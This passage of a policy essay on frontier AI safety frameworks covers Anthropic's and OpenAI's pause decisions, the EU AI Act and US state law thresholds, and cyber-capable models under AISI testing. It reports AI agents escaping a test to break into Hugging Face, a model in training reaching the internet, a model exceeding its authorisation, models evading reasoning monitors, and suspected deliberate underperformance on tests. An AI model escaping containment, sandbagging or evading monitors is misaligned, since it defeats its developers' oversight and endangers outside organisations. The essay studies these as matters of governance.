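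| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Show the same for well-resourced groups |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on capabilities, monitoring and the level of risk | Show that the systems will not do so |
| Double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, and attempt ambitious security research | Show that neither states nor malicious insiders can misuse the systems, and that the systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves |

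The last column lists the demanding standards, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will still delay a model that could double the pace of AI progress if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic also promises to match their safeguards. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

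Anthropic has replaced its old pledge with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals and dates. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. One goal was to build an automated system at least as good at finding ways round its weapons classifiers as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this on 6 October 2026, ahead of its deadline of 1 January 2027. A dated goal like this is easier to check than a promise to keep risks "acceptable". But Anthropic chooses goals that it expects to achieve, so completing them all would not mean that its models are safe enough.

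Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report. If the justification depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. An outside review is required only when the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk.

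In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. They can both be right, because honesty helps people who have yet to decide how far to trust Anthropic, but not those who already relied on its promises.

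The timing counts against Anthropic. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company that made it. Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected such harm, but it concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". Outsiders should assume that any company may do the same with its next promise.

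### The AI research threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American regulators in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for automated AI R&D. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

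The two statements are compatible, and by acting on a forecast Anthropic gives itself more time to prepare. The answer also depends heavily on how the threshold is defined. In April Anthropic had specified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers. In October METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as a year before, just short of a doubling. But METR compared progress before and after October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the threshold has been met.

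Under the wording of version 3.0, a finding about future models would not by itself make an outside review compulsory, because that rule concerns models the company already has. (Anthropic has since revised the policy several times.)

Soon afterwards Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), the company also introduced a 14-day period after training in which it may not use a new model to speed up further development.

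Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, and it says the pause was voluntary. Investors did not seem to mind: HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that the shares were up 8%. But a voluntary pause gives outsiders less to plan with than a rule would, because they can't know whether Anthropic will pause again or for how long.

### OpenAI's ratings and pauses in 2026

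OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities, and the two ratings that matter most are High and Critical. A Critical rating requires safeguards even during development and internal use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is rated Critical for cybersecurity if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

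On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes this as a precaution. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to the models OpenAI released in July. Later that month OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

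More pauses followed. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

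On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. It began to release Astra two days later. By then, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had encrypted stored copies of the model, set up monitoring of all internal use that involved tools, and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as those for working exploits.

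The framework led OpenAI to stop work and pay for safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough, less than four weeks after it first warned that the model might be Critical.

Later in September, another model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents.

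On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings measure what a model can do, so they include no separate threshold for its tendency to exceed its instructions. The decision to drop the release therefore seems to have come from OpenAI's general judgement and not from a capability threshold.

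Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists its ratings as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the new rating but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough "if it mattered most".

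### Why thresholds weaken as models improve

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Its predecessor had scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. A perfect score is good evidence that a model has reached a threshold, but the test, like METR's hardest tasks, can no longer distinguish between stronger models. OpenAI has already retired two tests of whether hidden instructions in documents and web pages can hijack an agent, because recent models do too well on them. Its cybersecurity ratings can't distinguish between stronger models either, because GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and any stronger successor all get Critical, the top level.

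Low scores have also become harder to trust. On OpenAI's own tests of high-level biology, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. The two sets of tests may instead measure different things, but his explanation is plausible. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the company's monitors did not detect it.

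As capabilities get harder to measure, companies say instead that they cannot rule a capability out. Acting on that doubt is cautious and gives them time to prepare. But how much doubt is too much depends on who is judging. As models improve, a company will be able to rule out less and less, until nearly every new model gets the same rating. What matters then is whether the safeguards are good enough, and companies have even fewer agreed tests for safeguards than for capabilities.

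Rivals' progress also reduces what a pause can achieve. If a company pauses while a rival carries on without comparable safeguards, the dangerous capability is delayed by the length of the pause or by the rival's lag, whichever is shorter. A six-month pause gives society six more months to prepare if the rival is a year behind, but only two if the rival is two months behind, and the company still loses six. Amodei, defending the length of his own six-week delay, noted that only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

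This is the best argument for what Anthropic did in February, but it omits that two careless developers are more dangerous than one, and that a pause may persuade rivals or governments to act. The argument holds only if a rival is close behind, careless and unmoved by Anthropic's example. A close rival also weakens the pause commitment that Anthropic kept. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

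### What happens if the safeguards fail

These plans consist mostly of steps to stop a disaster from starting. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the companies' policies "implicitly assume that preventative measures will succeed", and that even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to be enough. A safeguard with a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping them all.

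Mengesha says the companies have clear triggers within each area of risk, but the triggers do not cover cases that cross areas or fall short of a threshold. His examples include a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further. In such a crisis, a developer, a cloud provider and a government might be discussing who should do what for the first time.

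He proposes a public registry in which all of them would file if-then plans in advance. A public authority would describe scenarios, and each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

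The bond would make it expensive to abandon a promise, which Anthropic could do without penalty in February. It is also the part companies are most likely to resist, as Mengesha more or less concedes, because published triggers limit managers' freedom and false alarms make the triggers look foolish. He thinks openness without legal force could still improve coordination a good deal. That seems right for sharing phone numbers and procedures, but less so for decisions that set a company's work back by months.

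OpenAI has made some progress on its internal response to incidents. When it replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The designers already knew about this incident, so the next one may be harder to catch. An alert also doesn't help the organisations under attack unless OpenAI warns them.

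### What outsiders can rely on

Outsiders can rarely check how a company applies its own rules. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If outsiders can't establish whether the responsible team exists, they can't judge its decisions.

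Independent reviewers help somewhat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company could leave it much as Anthropic left its pledge. After the signing, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed this remark and version 3.0 of the policy among reasons to doubt what the company stands for. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including a delay to Claude Mythos.

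The published plans still have uses. They put a company's promises on record, so Calvin and others can compare the versions and object. A rating that obliges the company to spend money and restrict its product is also a fairly credible warning, because the company has little reason to exaggerate. A government could use the ratings to trigger its own measures, such as speeding up security work in hospitals once a developer reports a High rating for cybersecurity.

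But the warning may be short. OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in just under seven months, so an 18-month hospital programme that started at the High rating would have been less than half finished. Planners also can't count on a developer to wait for them, since OpenAI released its first Critical model, with restrictions, two days after it confirmed the rating.

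## The EU AI Act and other laws with thresholds that can be changed

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their safety plans whenever they choose. A legislature can make such plans compulsory, but laws take much longer to change, and legislators have to write them for models that nobody has built yet.

In *How I Approach AI Policy*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who worked on the American government's AI Action Plan, wrote that existing laws and institutions could cope with the language models of 2025, with some adaptation. But he also expected later systems that act on their own over long periods and learn from experience, and he thought these might force governments to rethink almost everything. He guessed that companies would first build them between 2029 and 2035, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. A law strict enough for those systems could needlessly burden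 present ones, and it might guard against the wrong danger.

Ball prefers to wait for evidence. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, because models could not yet reason well enough to worry him, but he made a public, personal if-then commitment to change his position if they learned to. OpenAI then introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, and a year later he kept his commitment by supporting the successor bill, SB 53. But at METR's two doubling rates, time horizons grow threefold or eightfold in a year, so the evidence legislators wait for may be out of date by the time they vote.

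The European Union (EU) passed its law early instead and gave officials the power to adjust it.

### Which models the EU's stricter rules cover

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Part of it deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

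Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties under Article 55, as quoted in the compliance guide *GPAI models*. They must test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the supervisory body within the European Commission. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

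The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, gives three ways for a model to come under the stricter rules:

- Tests and benchmarks show that the model has "high impact capabilities".
- Its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, and the total is the model's training compute.) The law then presumes that the model has such capabilities.
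- The Commission designates the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros. Only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time.

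A provider can contest the presumption that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider has to demonstrate, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk. Compute therefore mainly determines who has to produce the evidence, since below the threshold someone has to show that a model does pose systemic risk.

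Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that it can adopt without reopening the whole law, although the European Parliament and the member governments can block it. The legislators thus expected the threshold to go out of date, but it was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026.

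This flexibility makes the law less predictable, so companies have a harder time working out their duties. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category, which serves more as a placeholder for what nobody knows about these models than as a concrete threshold. With a fixed definition, however, legislators would have had to revise the law each time the technology outgrew it.

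In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, which gives companies one way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter asks each provider of a model with systemic risk to write a safety framework and define its own risk levels. The EU relies partly on thresholds that companies set themselves, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can enforce the Act's duties.

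### How a compute threshold drifts

Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to a given performance to a third each year. (The real rate is uncertain.) After *t* years, a performance that once took 10^25 operations takes 10^25 / 3^*t*, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A new model with the same capabilities is then well below the threshold, and the law no longer presumes that it is dangerous. If the original training cost €45 million, the new training costs €5 million after two years, even if the price of compute has not fallen.

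To keep covering the same capabilities, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. This would bring in many more developers, including quite small ones, which Bernardi and colleagues considered impractical. But the largest companies also use more compute each year, so a growing number of models exceed 10^25 without being near the frontier. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the leaders.

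The Act's wording favours raising the threshold. Under Article 51 the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", and in 2024 the European Commission wrote of continuing to "single out the most advanced models". Raising the threshold makes sense for dangers that only the strongest models pose, such as a sudden acceleration of AI research, but less sense for help with biological weapons, which is as dangerous from a cheap model as from an expensive one. A single threshold can't suit both kinds of danger. The Commission could raise it and designate dangerous models below it one by one, but the number of such models would grow each year.

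Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does while it answers. Ball says the compute thresholds in SB 1047 were outdated before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He gives no details, but OpenAI previewed o1 that month, and models like o1 do better when they have more computing time to answer. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

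### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

In late August the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, including how they protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor them once they are on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had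 not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

It is not quite clear how much force these requests had. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as that suggests. The Act allows the Commission to require documents from providers of general-purpose models and to fine those that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can do its own evaluation of the model.

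On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to the incidents with OpenAI's agents by telling journalists that providers should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on providers' own information, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

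These powers put the Commission in a stronger position than the British government, whose access to unreleased models seems to depend on agreement. But they help only if the Commission's staff can measure what a model can do, which METR has found increasingly hard. A recall would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing those agents, not selling them. A recall also cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model.

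### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with much the same structure. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't.

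The laws cover catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if an AI model contributed to it by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
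|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| First official advice on updating the law | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

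The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves each company to define the capability thresholds in its framework. The company must review the framework every year, but it can still rewrite its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company only to its current promises. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, so the law covers some of what happens before a release.

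California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions once a year, so that "frontier model" continues to mean a model at the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature has to pass a new law to change the thresholds. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

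The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a call for public comments that closed in June 2026, lists what the reviewers have to consider. They should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply to it. These aims are sensible, but they favour compute thresholds over capability tests, even if compute becomes a worse guide to danger.

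The first version of New York's law applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

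The final act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that office can require additional reports and publications from developers. The text gives it no express power to change the thresholds, but lets it recommend updates in a yearly report. New York can therefore change what developers must disclose more quickly than it can change which developers are covered.

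Some critics would not trust an agency with even that much. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the first version of the act because it left nearly every important judgement to officials, including what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The final version partly addresses this by defining catastrophic risk much more precisely. But if only legislators can change the numbers in a law, they have to find time to update them.

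The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which the other two laws do not. The auditor sees unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the findings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the three laws.

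In August 2026, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI still had a preparedness team. The audit would help with this problem because an auditor has to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority. But the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework could pass.

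The audits also start late. Illinois enacted the law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, about 18 months before the audit duty begins. The duty isn't tied to a level of capability, so it can still apply if AI progresses rapidly before then, but it is less certain that auditors will still be able to understand what they are auditing.

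### Regulating the company instead of the model

The revenue test makes these laws similar to the entity-based regulation that Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025, in which duties apply to the company rather than to a particular model. Bank regulators similarly supervise the whole bank without first having to find that one of its loans is dangerous.

Regulating the company instead of the model has clear advantages when models change every few months, because the regulator doesn't need a new definition for each one. It can look at security, staffing and internal use across the company, including work on models it may never release. The law also still covers the company if a better training algorithm brings its models below a compute threshold. The three states get only some of these advantages, because their laws consider a company's revenue only if it has trained, or started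 to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

A revenue threshold can exclude developers of dangerous models. In California, a developer that exceeds the compute threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a safety framework. It only has to publish a basic report on each model and report critical incidents. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so it can miss a start-up that has billions from investors but no product. A test based on research spending would cover that start-up, but not a small company that uses little compute to match an old frontier model. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, performance that once took 10^26 operations takes only 10^25 after about two years and one month.

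Open-weight copies are even harder to cover. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used or intends to use, so someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training would probably not count. The California Legislature acknowledged part of the problem in the bill's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

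Most of the duties in the European and American laws regulate developer conduct by requiring companies to test, report, publish and keep their commitments. These requirements make as much sense for a model from 2030 as for one from 2026. The compute and revenue thresholds only determine which companies have these duties. Few provisions track capability directly. The EU's are the capability test in Article 51, the power to designate individual models, and the Commission's own evaluations. The American states mostly rely on the companies' frameworks to track capability.

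Conduct rules do little about a capability once it has spread to people who ignore the law or live outside its jurisdiction. A legislature can get some warning from the leading companies' incident reports, which may show what less careful users will be able to do a year or two later.

### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. These rules depend on what people use the AI for, so a better model doesn't make them obsolete. An employer who uses AI to reject applicants has to ensure human oversight, whether the model dates from 2024 or 2028.

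Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. Shortly before the first date, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. That is a fair reason, because companies can hardly follow a rule if nobody has worked out what it requires in practice.

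The first delay is 16 months. Even at the slower of METR's two rates, AI's time horizon would grow about 5-fold in that time. When the Thames planners found they needed more time to prepare, they moved the decision on the Barrier to an earlier date and kept the final deadline. The EU instead delayed the protection itself, although nobody had found that the danger would come later.

The same package shows that the EU can also add rules quickly. From 2 December 2026, the package bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images appeared there, so legislators could see the harm the ban was meant to prevent. The harm from a biased hiring system is much harder to see, and its victims may never know they were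 affected.

Delays also discourage companies from preparing early. A company that paid to be ready by August 2026 gained no legal advantage over one that waited, and both now have less reason to expect the December 2027 deadline to hold. The EU could have limited this damage by postponing each duty only until the relevant standard was ready and setting a final date it would not move.

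## Claude Mythos Preview and the time defenders had to prepare

The people who protect hospitals, banks and ministries from cyberattacks need to be ready before attackers get AI that hacks as well as the leading companies' models do. They can't postpone that deadline, as legislators can when companies are not ready. In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders some notice by announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic at first let only selected organisations use the model, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

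### Delaying the spread of a capability or preventing it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy specialist Helen Toner argued for using such an interval, the adaptation buffer. The buffer runs out as the capability gets cheaper to reproduce. She estimates that within a couple of years, a laptop with a high-end gaming chip can often do what once needed a world-class computing cluster.

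In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what a capability will let criminals do and ends when the capability is widely available. Companies can lengthen it by running trials of how much their models help a would-be attacker, which gives earlier warning, and by keeping new models private for some months or years, which delays wide availability.

Some advocates of nonproliferation want to permanently prevent AI capabilities from spreading, by tracking advanced chips, keeping model weights secret and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks this would fail and threaten people's freedom. She compares it to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by monitoring a few enrichment plants, but they would end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment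 Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Her argument concerns fixed levels of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, so it doesn't count against policies aimed only at the strongest models at any given time. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, even though they can't stop someone from using eight in a basement.

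Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Defenders would get no buffer if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Operators of power grids or water systems may also take too long to change how they work. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. A restricted release doesn't protect against the developer's own agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test.

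### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with a partner programme, Project Glasswing, according to Assured (2026). The programme gave organisations that secure critical software access to the model. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that by the time of the announcement the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in major operating systems and web browsers. Eight days later, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, warned business leaders in an open letter that AI was learning to do work that had previously required a small number of highly skilled criminals, Computer Weekly reported.

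Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. On 6 October it merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, which CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes.

| Tier | Who can join | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis |
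| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised attempts to break into systems, to test them |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the American government | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, with the fewest restrictions |

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and believes the true impact is at least five times higher. These are the company's own figures, and they count all the flaws found, whether or not anyone has repaired them.

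Repair is much slower. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The projects' maintainers would otherwise have had to do this filtering themselves. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) cites experts who consider repair the real bottleneck. The American government has a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on such flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the programme's promises were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

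Access could also end without warning. Late on a Friday in June, the American government locked all non-American users out of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. A hospital outside the United States therefore depended on the American government as well as Anthropic for its time to prepare. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the British AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing frontier models again by October.

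### What the AI Security Institute measured

AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, much as METR does for software tasks. It first found that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A length that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, compared with about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five months.

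AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without help. In one, The Last Ones, a complete attack takes 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The network is small and weakly defended, with no staff fighting back and no defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

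AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on this range in April. On 30 April it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete an end-to-end range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one model family. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest set of shorter tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time. That difference is too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 solved one task in under 11 minutes that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

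A second company, OpenAI, thus had a comparable model about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. From then on, the time defenders had to prepare also depended on whom OpenAI allowed to use its model and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only about two months later, broke in every time it completed a run, and so did GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

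AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The tests also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the differences between them shouldn't reassure organisations much.

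A range also makes progress look more abrupt than it is. A model that fails at the last obstacle in every attempt gets the same result as one that fails at the first, if AISI counts only complete solutions. The security company Irregular found a large but less dramatic improvement when it tested the same two generations on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

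| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

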